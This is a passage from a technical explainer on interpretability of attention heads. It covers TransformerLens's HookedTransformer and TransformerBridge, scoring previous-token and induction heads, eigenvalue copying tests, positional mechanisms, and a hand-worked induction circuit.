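| 4 | `attn-only-4l` | `gelu-4l` | `solu-4l` |

GELU is a standard non-linear function for MLPs. SoLU is an alternative that Anthropic designed to make individual neurons easier to interpret. All 12 models have a residual stream of width 512 and were trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from the web-text collection C4 and 20% from Python code. Models with the same number of layers started from the same random weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so a difference between `attn-only-2l` and `gelu-2l` should come from the MLPs.

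Nanda's notebook doesn't give the number of heads or the position encoding method, but both are in the loaded model's settings, under `model.cfg.n_heads` and `model.cfg.positional_embedding_type`. If each head has 64 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, a width of 512 would mean eight heads per layer. These models are narrower than the 768-wide ones that Elhage and colleagues studied, and head numbers from that paper don't refer to the same heads here.

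Each toy model comes with about 200 saved checkpoints, with more of them from early in training. A researcher can load any of them by adding `checkpoint_index` to the loading call, and can compare checkpoints to see how a head forms. The library also includes larger SoLU models of up to 12 layers and 340 million parameters, which researchers can use to check whether a finding from a toy model holds at the size of GPT-2 Medium.

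### From HookedTransformer to TransformerBridge

`HookedTransformer` is a single implementation of the transformer, with switches for the differences between model families. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* explains that users can therefore run the same analysis code on another model by changing the model's name. Nanda's notebook does this to repeat its search for induction heads on DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with half the layers. But the shared code is hard to read, and somebody has to rebuild every new architecture inside it.

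Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over from Nanda's group of early developers as primary maintainer in April 2024, after the researcher Joseph Bloom approached him. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer promised that minor releases would no longer break existing code, as some had in the 1.x series. He also reported that missing models were among users' most common complaints. He listed possible remedies, including a general wrapper for models from Hugging Face, whose website and software distribute most open models, but thought it "very likely" that none of these ideas would be the answer.

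The wrapper was released as version 3.0 on 17 April 2026. A $10,000 request for Meyer's share of the work had been posted on the funding site Manifund. Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, replaced Meyer as primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release, though the project still lists both as maintainers.

Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, describes the new class, `TransformerBridge`, as an inversion of the old design. It runs Hugging Face's own implementation of a model and places hook points around the parts. For each architecture, code called an adapter records which part is which, such as the embedding and the attention. Version 3.0 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Thousands of the 9,000 models share an architecture, though, and the project has not tested every one from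 end to end.

Running Hugging Face's code also has drawbacks. Fast implementations of attention don't expose the scores and patterns, so the bridge makes the model use a slower one. According to a warning in the TransformerLens source code, this shifts results by about 0.001 compared with Hugging Face's default. The bridge also can't start a run partway through the layers, because Hugging Face's code controls the loop over them.

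The change most likely to catch out someone who studies heads concerns the weights. `HookedTransformer` folds and centres them on loading, while the bridge keeps them as published. The TransformerLens migration guide tells users to restore the old treatment by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Old and new code look almost identical:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
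bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

Leaving out the last line doesn't change attention patterns or the loss, because the processing doesn't affect them. It can change any score that depends on W_Q, W_K or W_V, because the published matrices don't include the scale γ. The size of the residual stream and a head's contribution to a logit can also change.

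Removing a head by setting its z to zero can give a different loss depending on whether TransformerLens has processed the weights. Suppose a head's output is 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from its value bias. Processing moves that 0.5 into the layer's output bias, so setting z to zero removes only 1.0. With the published weights, it removes the full 1.5. Both versions are valid, but a comparison with an older paper needs to use the same version as that paper.

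Compatibility mode has had bugs on newer architectures. According to the change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, it crashed on GLM models and shifted log-probabilities by 0.03 on StarCoder2. Routine checks missed both bugs because they skipped this mode, and the developers fixed them in mid-2026. On Google's VaultGemma, the mode changed the logits by 9.6 even with every processing step switched off, and the developers excluded that test instead of fixing the cause. Correct processing leaves the loss unchanged, so measuring it before and after enabling the mode is a quick check.

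For the toy models, `HookedTransformer` is still the safer choice. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package* includes an adapter for Nanda's older SoLU models, but `attn-only-2l` may not load, because the bridge picks an adapter by the architecture name in a model's Hugging Face settings. The function `check_model_support` checks whether a given model has an adapter. Checkpoints are a more definite limitation, because as of June 2026 the bridge's checkpoint options covered only the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI and a set of GPT-2 replications from Stanford. Anyone who wants to train a new toy model can use `boot_native`, which builds a small one with random weights.

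TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says the next major version will remove `HookedTransformer`, though old code will run throughout the 3.x series. Old hook names such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` also still work in the bridge, but new names such as `blocks.0.hook_in` are preferred.

Development sped up after the launch. By September 2026 the project counted more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. Many of the new adapters came from a single set of changes with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author. In April, Larson had announced plans for a tool that would have Claude draft adapters for contributors to complete.

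### nnsight and pyvene

Two other open-source libraries, nnsight and pyvene, let researchers read and change a model's internal values. A guide on skills.cat recommends nnsight for very large models because it can run experiments on remote machines through a service called NDIF. Garcon did something similar inside Anthropic. The guide recommends pyvene to people who want to describe a causal intervention at a higher level instead of writing each hook themselves.

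It also recommends both libraries for models that aren't transformers, but that advice is partly out of date because TransformerLens now has experimental support for Mamba, an architecture without attention. Studying single heads in small models doesn't require remote machines, and the separate head weights and factored products are the stronger reason to choose TransformerLens.

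## How are the heads of a model scored and labelled?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and the largest models have thousands, so researchers use automatic scores to find the ones worth a closer look. Most scores compare a head's attention pattern with the pattern expected of a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head. Others measure a head's output, either during a run or from its weights alone.

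### The expected attention patterns

TransformerLens includes a function, `detect_head`, that scores every head in a model against an expected attention pattern. The library supplies patterns for the three kinds of head. Each pattern is a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each querying position and a column for each position it could attend to. A one marks a cell where that kind of head should put its attention. For the six tokens "cat sat down cat sat down", the matrices are:

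```
        previous token   duplicate token   induction
cat     0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
sat     1 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
down    0 1 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
cat     0 0 1 0 0 0      1 0 0 0 0 0       0 1 0 0 0 0
sat     0 0 0 1 0 0      0 1 0 0 0 0       0 0 1 0 0 0
down    0 0 0 0 1 0      0 0 1 0 0 0       0 0 0 1 0 0
```

The previous-token matrix has 1s just below the diagonal, whatever the text. The duplicate-token matrix has a 1 wherever an earlier token is identical to the current one. The induction matrix is the duplicate-token matrix shifted one column to the right, which moves each 1 from the earlier copy to the token after it. In the last row, the earlier "down" is at position 2, so the 1 moves to position 3, where the second "cat" is.

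The code compares token numbers, not words. GPT-2's tokenizer gives different numbers to "The" at the start of a text and " The" after a space, so the detector does not count one as a copy of the other.

The patterns can also overlap. In "cat sat cat", "sat" is both the token after the first "cat" and the token just before the second, so a previous-token head also scores on the induction test. Text with many close repeats is therefore poorly suited to telling the two kinds of head apart.

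### Two ways to measure the match

The detector offers two measures, called "mul" and "abs". If A is the head's attention pattern, D is the expected pattern and n is the number of tokens, they are:

mul = Σ A_ij D_ij / Σ A_ij

abs = 1 − (1/n) Σ |A_ij − D_ij|

"Mul", the default, is the share of the head's attention that falls on the expected cells. "Abs" measures how close the whole pattern is to the expected one, on a scale from −1 to 1. TransformerLens' documentation for the *transformer_lens.head_detector module* recommends "mul" for quick exploration and "abs" for precise predictions. A researcher who expects a head to give 0.2 of its attention to one token and 0.8 to another can put those numbers in the matrix, and "abs" will be higher the closer the head comes to that split. "Mul" is the same whether the split is 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 0.2.

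A perfect previous-token head scores 0.8 with "mul" on a text of five tokens. The last four tokens each put all their attention on the token before, but the first has no predecessor and can only attend to itself, so four of the five units of attention are on expected cells. Setting `exclude_bos=True` removes the first column from the calculation. This drops the first token's attention to itself and the second token's correct attention to the first. The three remaining units are all on expected cells, so the score is 1.0.

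When the expected pattern contains only zeros and ones and no cells are left out, both measures rank the heads in the same order. Suppose a row of the expected pattern has r ones and the head puts total attention a on those cells. The differences in that row add up to (r − a) on the expected cells and (1 − a) on the rest. Summing over all rows gives abs = 2 × mul − R/n, where R is the number of ones in the whole matrix. R and n depend only on the text, so R/n is the same for every head and doesn't affect the ranking.

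The two measures can differ sharply when the first column is excluded. For example, an idle head might give 95% of its attention to the beginning-of-sequence marker and 5% to the previous token. On five tokens with `exclude_bos=True`, the "mul" score is a perfect 1.0 because it is calculated from only the remaining 5%, all of which falls on the expected cells. The "abs" score is 0.43. A high "mul" score with this option should therefore be checked against how much attention was left to measure.

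A similar option, `exclude_current_token`, removes the diagonal. It matters most for duplicate-token heads, because a head that attends to tokens identical to the current one will usually attend to the current one too. If such a head splits its attention evenly between all copies in "cat sat down cat sat down", it scores 0.25 by default and 1.0 without the diagonal.

The highest possible score also depends on the text. Only three of the six rows in the induction matrix above contain a one, so by default even a perfect induction head scores 0.5. It would score close to zero on a paragraph with few repeated words. Scores from different texts are not comparable, and the library does not set a threshold for labelling a head, so researchers have to choose their own.

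The head detector can return wrong scores without warning when a user passes it a list of texts and one of the three named patterns. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), which reproduces the source as it stood when version 3.0 came out, shows that the function calls itself on each text but passes on only the model, the text and the pattern. It drops the choice of measure, the choice of heads and both exclusions. A user who asks for `exclude_bos=True` on a list of five-token texts would get 0.8 for the perfect previous-token head instead of 1.0. Calling the function on one text at a time and averaging the results avoids this.

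The other problem affects users who supply their own cache to save time. With "mul", the function applies the exclusions by writing zeros into the cached attention patterns, so any later measurement from the same cache will be missing that attention.

### Why the standard test uses random tokens

On ordinary text, a head can look like an induction head without doing induction. Suppose "Barack Obama" appears early in an article and "Barack" appears again later. An induction head would attend from the second "Barack" to "Obama" because "Obama" followed the first "Barack". Another head might do the same because its weights associate the two names, as in the skip-trigrams of one-layer models. That head would attend to "Obama" even if the first "Barack" had never appeared.

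Olsson and colleagues separate the two cases by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Nothing a model learned in training helps it predict the next random token, so it can only use the earlier copy in the context. They define an induction head entirely by its behaviour on such sequences. The head must do prefix matching (attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one) and copying (raising the logit of the token it attends to).

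For the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated them to make four copies in a row and put a start-of-sequence token in front. They then averaged the attention weights from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies, and averaged again over ten such sequences. (The paper's description refers to tokens that "preceded" the earlier copy, but its formula, [A][B] … [A] → [B], makes clear that they follow it.) The previous-token score is the average attention from each token to the one before it, on text from the training data.

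Anyone who reimplements the prefix-matching score has to decide how to treat several earlier copies. A token in the fourth copy has three correct places to attend to, and its attention weights on them can't add up to more than 1. Over the second, third and fourth copies, each token has six target cells and at most three units of attention, so a plain average over cells can't exceed 0.5. Elsewhere the paper describes the score as the average fraction of attention on the expected token, which could reach 1. With only two copies of the random tokens, the two versions agree. The code below uses two copies to score the heads in layer 1 of `attn-only-2l`, the toy model loaded earlier:

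```python
import torch
rand = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, 25))
bos = torch.full((10, 1), model.tokenizer.bos_token_id)
tokens = torch.cat([bos, rand, rand], dim=1)
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.1.attn.hook_pattern"]
targets = pattern.diagonal(offset=-24, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)[..., 2:]
print(targets.mean(dim=(0, -1)))
```

The earlier copy of each token is 25 positions back, so the token after it is 24 back. The `diagonal` call collects the cells at that offset, and `[..., 2:]` drops the first two, which come before the second copy begins. The last line prints one score for each head.

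Because the distance is always 24, a head that attended 24 positions back regardless of the tokens would also get a perfect score. Repeating the test with random sequences of a different length would reveal such a head.

### Matching without copying

Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, so a head can do one without the other. One-layer models contain many heads that copy, but none that match prefixes in this way. Olsson and colleagues found the opposite in their models with more than 16 layers, where a few heads scored well on prefix matching but had a negative copying score. They named these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and left them unexplained. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) call them anti-induction heads, which suppress repeated patterns. An attention pattern alone can't distinguish them from induction heads. After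 "The cat sat down. The cat", both would attend to "sat", but an anti-induction head would make "sat" less likely to come next.

To measure copying, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 random tokens without repeating them. They multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct effect on every logit, subtracted the mean effect and set all negative values to zero. They then compared how much the head raised the attended token's logit with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sample, and rescaled the result so that 1 means the head raised only the attended token's logit and −1 means it raised only the logits of other tokens.

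Setting the negative values to zero gives a head that strongly lowers the attended token's logit the same score as one that leaves it at the average, provided both raise the logits of other tokens. A researcher has to look at the logits before that step to confirm that a head suppresses a token.

Heads that match prefixes are more likely to copy, especially those with the highest prefix-matching scores. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear group of heads far above chance. This group stood out more sharply in small models than in large ones.

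### Testing for copying from the weights

A copying head can also be identified without running the model on any text. In such a head's full OV circuit, the matrix W_U W_OV W_E, tokens should raise their own logits. Elhage and colleagues used the matrix's eigenvalues to test for this.

An eigenvector v of the table M is a weighted combination of tokens for which Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. When λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. An eigenvector usually has both positive and negative entries, so it describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. Tokens in each group raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other.

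A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex numbers. The team's models had a similar spread before training. After training, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. A simple summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if they are all positive, −1 if they are all negative and close to 0 for a random matrix. In TransformerLens, the calculation takes three lines:

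```python
full_OV = model.W_E @ model.OV @ model.W_U
eigs = full_OV.eigenvalues
copying = eigs.sum(-1).real / eigs.abs().sum(-1)
```

This test classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. Reading the largest entries in the tables by hand led to the same conclusion.

Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. Consider an invented vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "sat", and a head with this table:

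| Effect on the logit of | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "sat" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | −1 | −2 |
| "sat" | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, so the summary is a perfect 1. Yet when the head attends to "cat", it lowers the logit of "cat" by 1 and raises that of "sat" by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction. A single token such as "cat" is a difference between two long, almost parallel vectors, and the head can affect it quite differently from either.

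If the eigenvalues add up to a positive number, tokens raise their own logits on average, though individual tokens may not. This is because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the table's diagonal, which lists each token's effect on its own logit. In the example, both sums are 3.

Elhage and colleagues also considered defining copying by inspecting the diagonal directly, or by counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. A looser count only requires the token's own logit to be among the few it raises most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a space. These definitions mostly agreed with the eigenvalues, but the team did not think any of them fully captured the idea. In slightly larger models, some heads copy the gender, number or tense of a nearby word instead of the word itself, and whether that counts as copying depends on the definition.

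Prefix matching has a weight-based test too, though it needs some text to identify the previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues first gave every earlier head k a weight p_k, its average attention to the previous token on a sample text. For the head h under test, they then computed

W = Σ_k p_k W_E^T W_QK^h W_OV^k W_E

Each entry of W is the attention score that h gives a position, given the current token and the token just before that position. Large positive values on the diagonal mean that h attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current token. The test score is the sum of the diagonal. In small attention-only models, both weight-based tests correlated well with the scores from random tokens. This agreement is reassuring because the two approaches could easily have gone wrong in different ways. The weights are much harder to interpret in models with MLPs, so Olsson and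 colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour.

### Grouping heads without a pattern in mind

With all these tests, researchers look for something they have already thought of. Baker and colleagues tried to find groups of related heads without specifying an attention pattern in advance. They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, three million parameters and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

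The idea of susceptibility comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to an influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the mix of training data, for example towards legal text or computer code. The response is a change in how the model's loss depends on the weights of one head. This response provably equals a covariance with the sign reversed, so researchers can estimate it without retraining the model on new data.

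The estimate uses many small random changes to the head's weights, chosen so that few of them badly damage the model. For each change, the researchers record the model's overall loss and its loss on a particular token in a particular context. Suppose three changes raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on " sat" by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The covariance of the two losses is 0.02, so the part of the susceptibility that depends on the token is −0.02. The negative sign suggests that the head helps to predict " sat", since the changes that make the model worse overall also make that prediction worse. If the sign were positive, the changes that hurt the model would make " sat" more likely, which would suggest that the head normally makes it less likely.

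Baker and colleagues computed these values for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and arranged them in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation between rows.

The largest component was roughly the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second separated heads 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 1.6 and 1.7 from the other 11. An earlier study had identified those five heads as the model's induction circuit: two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. The same division appeared in all four versions of the model that the team trained from different random starting points.

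This is a notable result for a method that does not use attention patterns. However, the first component explained 95% of the variation in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1, while the second explained only 1.83% and 0.39%. Someone who did not know about induction heads could easily have ignored the second component. The analysis also put the previous-token and induction heads in the same group, so it showed which heads belong together but not what each one does.

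The researchers still needed hand-made categories to interpret the components. They defined six kinds of token, including word endings, closing brackets and repeats of an earlier pair of tokens, and checked which kinds had the most extreme values. The repeats dominated one end of the second component. A third component seemed to involve matching brackets, but corresponded less clearly to the heads the earlier study had linked to that task.

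The method also takes a lot of computation, because each head needs its own set of random changes. The researchers say the effect of the sampling settings is still poorly understood. The method has not replaced the simpler scores. A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), still identifies induction heads by the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. But it includes head 0.5, which attends to the current token, in the induction circuit, although the usual description of that circuit has no role for such a head.

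### How much a label means

Two heads with the same score can compute different things. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads choose between several candidate tokens by also using the tokens before each earlier copy of the current token. If a text contains "the cat sat" and "my cat ran" and ends with "the cat", a simple induction head might split its attention between "sat" and "ran", while a more selective one would favour "sat". The TransformerLens detector puts a one in the cells for both words, so with "mul" the two heads score the same for the final "cat".

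The scores also miss heads that match something other than identical tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, computed the average attention on the usual induction cells for heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, using ordinary text instead of random tokens. Early-layer induction heads often copied literally, but some in the middle layers matched more loosely. One attended from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream", because the words rhyme. "Gleam" had not appeared before, so this attention added nothing to the head's score. Some heads also do several unrelated things, and a test for one of them will not reveal the others.

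A head's score also does not measure how much the model depends on that head. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) studied a small transformer on a task that it could solve by matching and copying. The paper scored each second-layer head by its attention to the correct earlier token minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. One head had a low score, but removing the heads one at a time showed that it carried information the model needed. An explanation based only on the high-scoring heads would have left it out.

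## How does a head attend to the previous token?

A previous-token head must attend from each position i to position i − 1, whatever the tokens are. Its weights are the same for every text, and the attention score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. The vectors must therefore contain information about position, in a form that lets one fixed matrix give position i − 1 the highest score from any position i.

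A head working alone can't do this without such information. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove it with a start marker followed by the same word twice. If nothing encodes position, both copies of the word have the same key. The second copy then gives the first exactly the same score as itself, so the first gets less than half of the attention. The causal mask doesn't help because it only hides later positions. (Several layers together can in principle work out positions from the mask, since later tokens have more tokens to attend to.)

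### A shift as a rotation

The 2017 transformer paper gave each position a fixed vector made of sines and cosines. In the simplest case, position i gets the pair p_i = (cos wi, sin wi), where w is a frequency in radians per token. The pair is a point on a circle, and moving one token along the text turns it through the angle w. The turn is the same everywhere, so a single matrix R, with rows (cos w, −sin w) and (sin w, cos w), turns any p_j into p_{j+1}. If the part of W_QK that reads these two numbers equals R, the score is:

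p_i^T R p_j = p_i · p_{j+1} = cos(w(i − j − 1))

A head can attend to the previous token by rotating the position embeddings so that the attention score between query position i and key position j is largest when j = i − 1. Elhage and colleagues sketch the argument in a footnote and add that other rotations make the head attend to tokens at other distances.

One frequency is not enough. At w = 0.1, the previous token scores 1 and its neighbours on either side score 0.995, which is hardly a difference. At w = 1 the neighbours drop to 0.54, but the pair completes a full turn about every 6.3 tokens, so the token seven back scores 0.96. Adding up several frequencies removes most of these false matches:

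| Tokens back | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.995 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.995 | 2.41 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 2.15 |

The previous token's score is now 0.59 higher than either neighbour's, but after the softmax it gets only 1.8 times the weight of either. Multiplying W_QK by 10 increases the difference to 5.9 and the ratio to about 350. With large enough weights, the head can attend to the previous token arbitrarily sharply.

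Training doesn't always find a rotation. *Sparse attention 4*, a blog post, describes a toy network with two-dimensional position vectors. The previous token's vector moved in the opposite direction from those of the current token and the two earlier tokens, and the learned weights gave higher scores to pairs of vectors pointing in opposite directions. This finds the token before the last one but would not find the token before any of the others, so it solves only a very small task.

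### Where position enters the model

GPT-2 learns its position vectors instead of computing them from a formula, but the result is similar. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes their shape, and a step along a helix is still a rotation, plus a small shift along the axis. According to *gpt2 positional encs*, the position vectors are also roughly perpendicular to the token embeddings, so a head can read one with little interference from the other. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) separated the contributions of position and token in GPT-2's first layer and found that position favours nearby tokens regardless of the input token.

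The strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 small are a little deeper, in layers 2 to 4, and they don't need exact position vectors. Their attention barely changes when each block of ten neighbouring positions shares one averaged vector. By these layers, earlier heads have added positional information of their own, and several previous-token heads use it to give higher scores to more recent tokens. These heads also lower the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself. Because the mask hides all later tokens, the previous token gets the highest score. This method fails when a word occurs twice in a row, because both copies get the lower score.

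Other models keep position out of the residual stream. *Shortformer* (2020) adds position vectors to the inputs of the queries and keys at every layer, but not to the values. Elhage and colleagues used a similar scheme, with sinusoids, in their toy models. Rotary embeddings, which are common in recent large models, rotate the queries and keys themselves.

| Scheme | How position enters | Position vectors in the residual stream? |
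|---|---|---|
| Original transformer, GPT-2 | Added to the token embeddings once, at the start | Yes |
| Shortformer | Added to the inputs of queries and keys in every layer | No |
| Rotary (Gemma, Llama 3) | Rotates queries and keys in every layer | No |

In the first scheme, values include position vectors, so a head can copy a token's position as well as its identity. Elhage and colleagues compare position vectors to addresses that later heads could look up. The other two schemes prevent heads from copying positions this way, but they give heads in every layer the same clean positional signal.

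In a rotary model, each pair of entries in a query at position i turns through the angle wi, and each pair in a key at position j turns through wj. The dot product depends only on the difference between the two angles. Suppose every query is the same vector ψ and every key is ψ turned one step further. The score is then

Σ_k |ψ_k|² cos(w_k(i − j − 1))

where ψ_k is the pair of entries that turns at frequency w_k. This is the sum from the table above, except that training can set how much each frequency counts. *Deconstructing Positional Information* points out that rotary embeddings multiply position and content together, where other schemes add them. A rotary head that ignores the words therefore needs nearly identical queries and keys for every token.

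### High frequencies in rotary models

Barbero and colleagues looked for this construction in Google's Gemma 7B. Each of its heads has 128 frequencies, from one radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth. To estimate how much each frequency is used, they measured the average length of its pair of entries in the queries and keys, which limits how much the frequency can add to a score. Most of the length was in the low frequencies. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using the highest frequencies. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token. High-frequency use was a consistent sign of a positional head, and a head in Llama 3.1 8B that attends to the current token also used high frequencies.

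They also measured how closely the queries and keys lined up by comparing each score with the highest possible score for vectors of those lengths. For the head that attends to the current token, scores were 70% to 81% of the maximum on the six tokens with complete figures. For the previous-token head, they were 18% to 45% on seven tokens, so its match with the ideal construction is loose. The previous token still outscored the current one by at least 10.6, so the softmax gives it at least about 40,000 times the weight.

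Another Gemma head combines position with content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The head uses high frequencies to locate the previous token, and a very low frequency, which rotates very little over the length of a text, to distinguish the start marker from ordinary tokens.

In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to heads that attend any fixed distance back, in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a head if, on average, at least 10% of its attention went to one distance between zero and four tokens, which is a low threshold. On random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their usual attention to that distance, so the pattern doesn't depend on meaningful text.

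Before rotation, the heads' queries and keys varied little from token to token, as the construction requires. In each model, a single direction accounted for over 90% of either the queries or the keys on average. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, this happens because all token embeddings share a component that the head's weights pick out. In Qwen, the researchers attribute it to large biases. They then left about a tenth of the frequencies unrotated, choosing them from the fast, middle or slow third. The pattern weakened most when the unrotated frequencies were fast and least when they were slow. *WavePrune* (2026) notes that fast frequencies distinguish positions well but are unreliable over long distances.

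### A previous-token head in a toy model

In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Eoin Farrell examined head 0.3 of TransformerLens' two-layer attention-only model. He ran the model on random tokens with position vectors only, with token embeddings only, and with both.

With position vectors only, the token at position 8 gave its highest score to position 7. Positions 6 and 8 came next, with roughly equal scores, as the sum of cosines predicts. After the softmax, position 7 received nearly all the attention. With token embeddings only, the average score was the same everywhere except at the start marker, which received all the attention. With both, the head split its attention mainly between the start marker and position 7, and positions 6 and 8 received about 0.07 each.

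Token content affects where a mostly positional head attends. Layer normalisation probably causes part of the blurring in its attention pattern. If the position and token vectors at each position are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √2 times as long as either one. Normalisation then divides the positional part of both the query and the key by √2, which halves the positional score. If the previous token's score was 6 higher than another token's, it is now only 3 higher, and the ratio of their attention weights falls from about 400 to 20.

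Particular words can also shift the attention. The blog post *positional kernels of attention heads* splits each attention weight into a position factor and a content factor, which multiply because the softmax exponentiates a sum. If the position factor is 10 times larger for the previous token than for the one before it, but the content factor is 5 times larger for the earlier token, the previous token gets only twice as much attention. Farrell's averages over random tokens don't show such cases.

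The first position is an exception, because the head can't attend from position 1 to position 0 using position vectors alone. Adding the token embeddings makes the attention pattern look normal again, but the model still can't use a repeat that starts at position 0. When tokens A and B appeared at positions 1 and 2 and A appeared again later, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055. When the pair started at position 0, with no marker, the probability was 0.0000072. Farrell thinks the likely reason for this failure is that the model always had a marker at position 0 in training. He doesn't claim that the gap in the positional scores causes it, and the head's values or the induction head could also be responsible.

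Another head in layer 0 attends two tokens back. With position vectors only, it gives 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the previous one and 0.10 to the token three back. Token embeddings blur this into something like a weighted average of the last five tokens. Elhage and colleagues reported often seeing previous-token heads but not heads that attend two back, and suggested that two previous-token heads in succession might have the same effect. Farrell's example shows that a single head can learn to attend two back, though less sharply.

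### What the head writes

The head has to attend to the previous token, and its OV circuit has to store that token's identity in a form that later heads can distinguish from the current token's identity.

In an invented example, the stream has four numbers, "cat" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "sat" is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the head copied the previous token's vector unchanged, the stream at "sat" in "cat sat" would become (1, 1, 0, 0). The stream at "cat" in "sat cat" would be the same, so no later head could distinguish the two orders. If W_OV instead moves the first two numbers into the last two places, "cat sat" gives (0, 1, 1, 0) and "sat cat" gives (1, 0, 0, 1). The first two numbers now represent the current token, and the last two represent the previous one.

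Real models have room for this. Elhage and colleagues found that in wide models, token embeddings mostly use a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, and they believe other parts of the stream are often reserved for information about other tokens. These parts can be any set of directions that a later head's weights can pick out, and needn't line up with individual entries as they do in the example.

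Training may not have to learn a new location for the copy of the previous token's embedding. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, point out that multiplying a long vector by a random matrix almost always gives a vector nearly perpendicular to the original. For random unit vectors with d entries, the typical overlap is about 1/√d, or 0.04 at GPT-2 small's width of 768. In their simplified two-layer model, they therefore froze the first layer's value and output matrices at random values. The first head's output was a scrambled but consistent copy of the previous token's embedding, and the second layer could learn to match it with the original.

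A head rarely copies only the previous token. Its output is an average weighted by its attention, so in Farrell's example the output at position 8 also contains small contributions from the tokens at positions 6 and 8 and a large one from the marker. An induction head, which uses this output in its keys, has to extract the previous token's identity from that mixture.

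## How do a previous-token head and an induction head work together?

A previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into the residual stream at each position. An induction head in a later layer computes its keys from that information, so the key at each position represents the token before it. The query represents the current token. The induction head therefore attends most to the position just after an earlier copy of the current token, and predicts that the token at that position will come next.

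### The circuit worked by hand

In the text START A B C A, B follows the first A, so an induction head should predict B after the second A. Suppose the vocabulary contains only START, A, B and C, and the residual stream has eight numbers per position. The first four represent the current token, with a 1 in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere. The last four are initially zero.

The previous-token head, in layer 0, attends only to the previous position. Its OV circuit copies the first four numbers at that position into the last four numbers at the current position. START has nothing before it, so it attends to itself.

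The induction head, in layer 1, multiplies the first four numbers by 5 to get its query and uses the last four as its key. At the last A, the query is a 5 in A's slot, and only position 2 has an A in its last four numbers:

| Position | Current token | Previous token, from layer 0 | Score from the last A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | START | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | START | 0 | 0.007 |
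| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Exponentiating the 5 gives 148.4 and exponentiating each zero gives 1, so B gets 148.4 / 152.4, or 0.974 of the attention. If the OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of any token that gets the head's full attention, it raises B's logit by 3.9, A's by 0.05 and the other two by 0.03 each.

Any other token in B's position would also get a score of 5, because the key there contains only the A before it. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about trained induction heads, whose attention depends very little on the identity of the token they attend to. The circuit therefore also works on random tokens.

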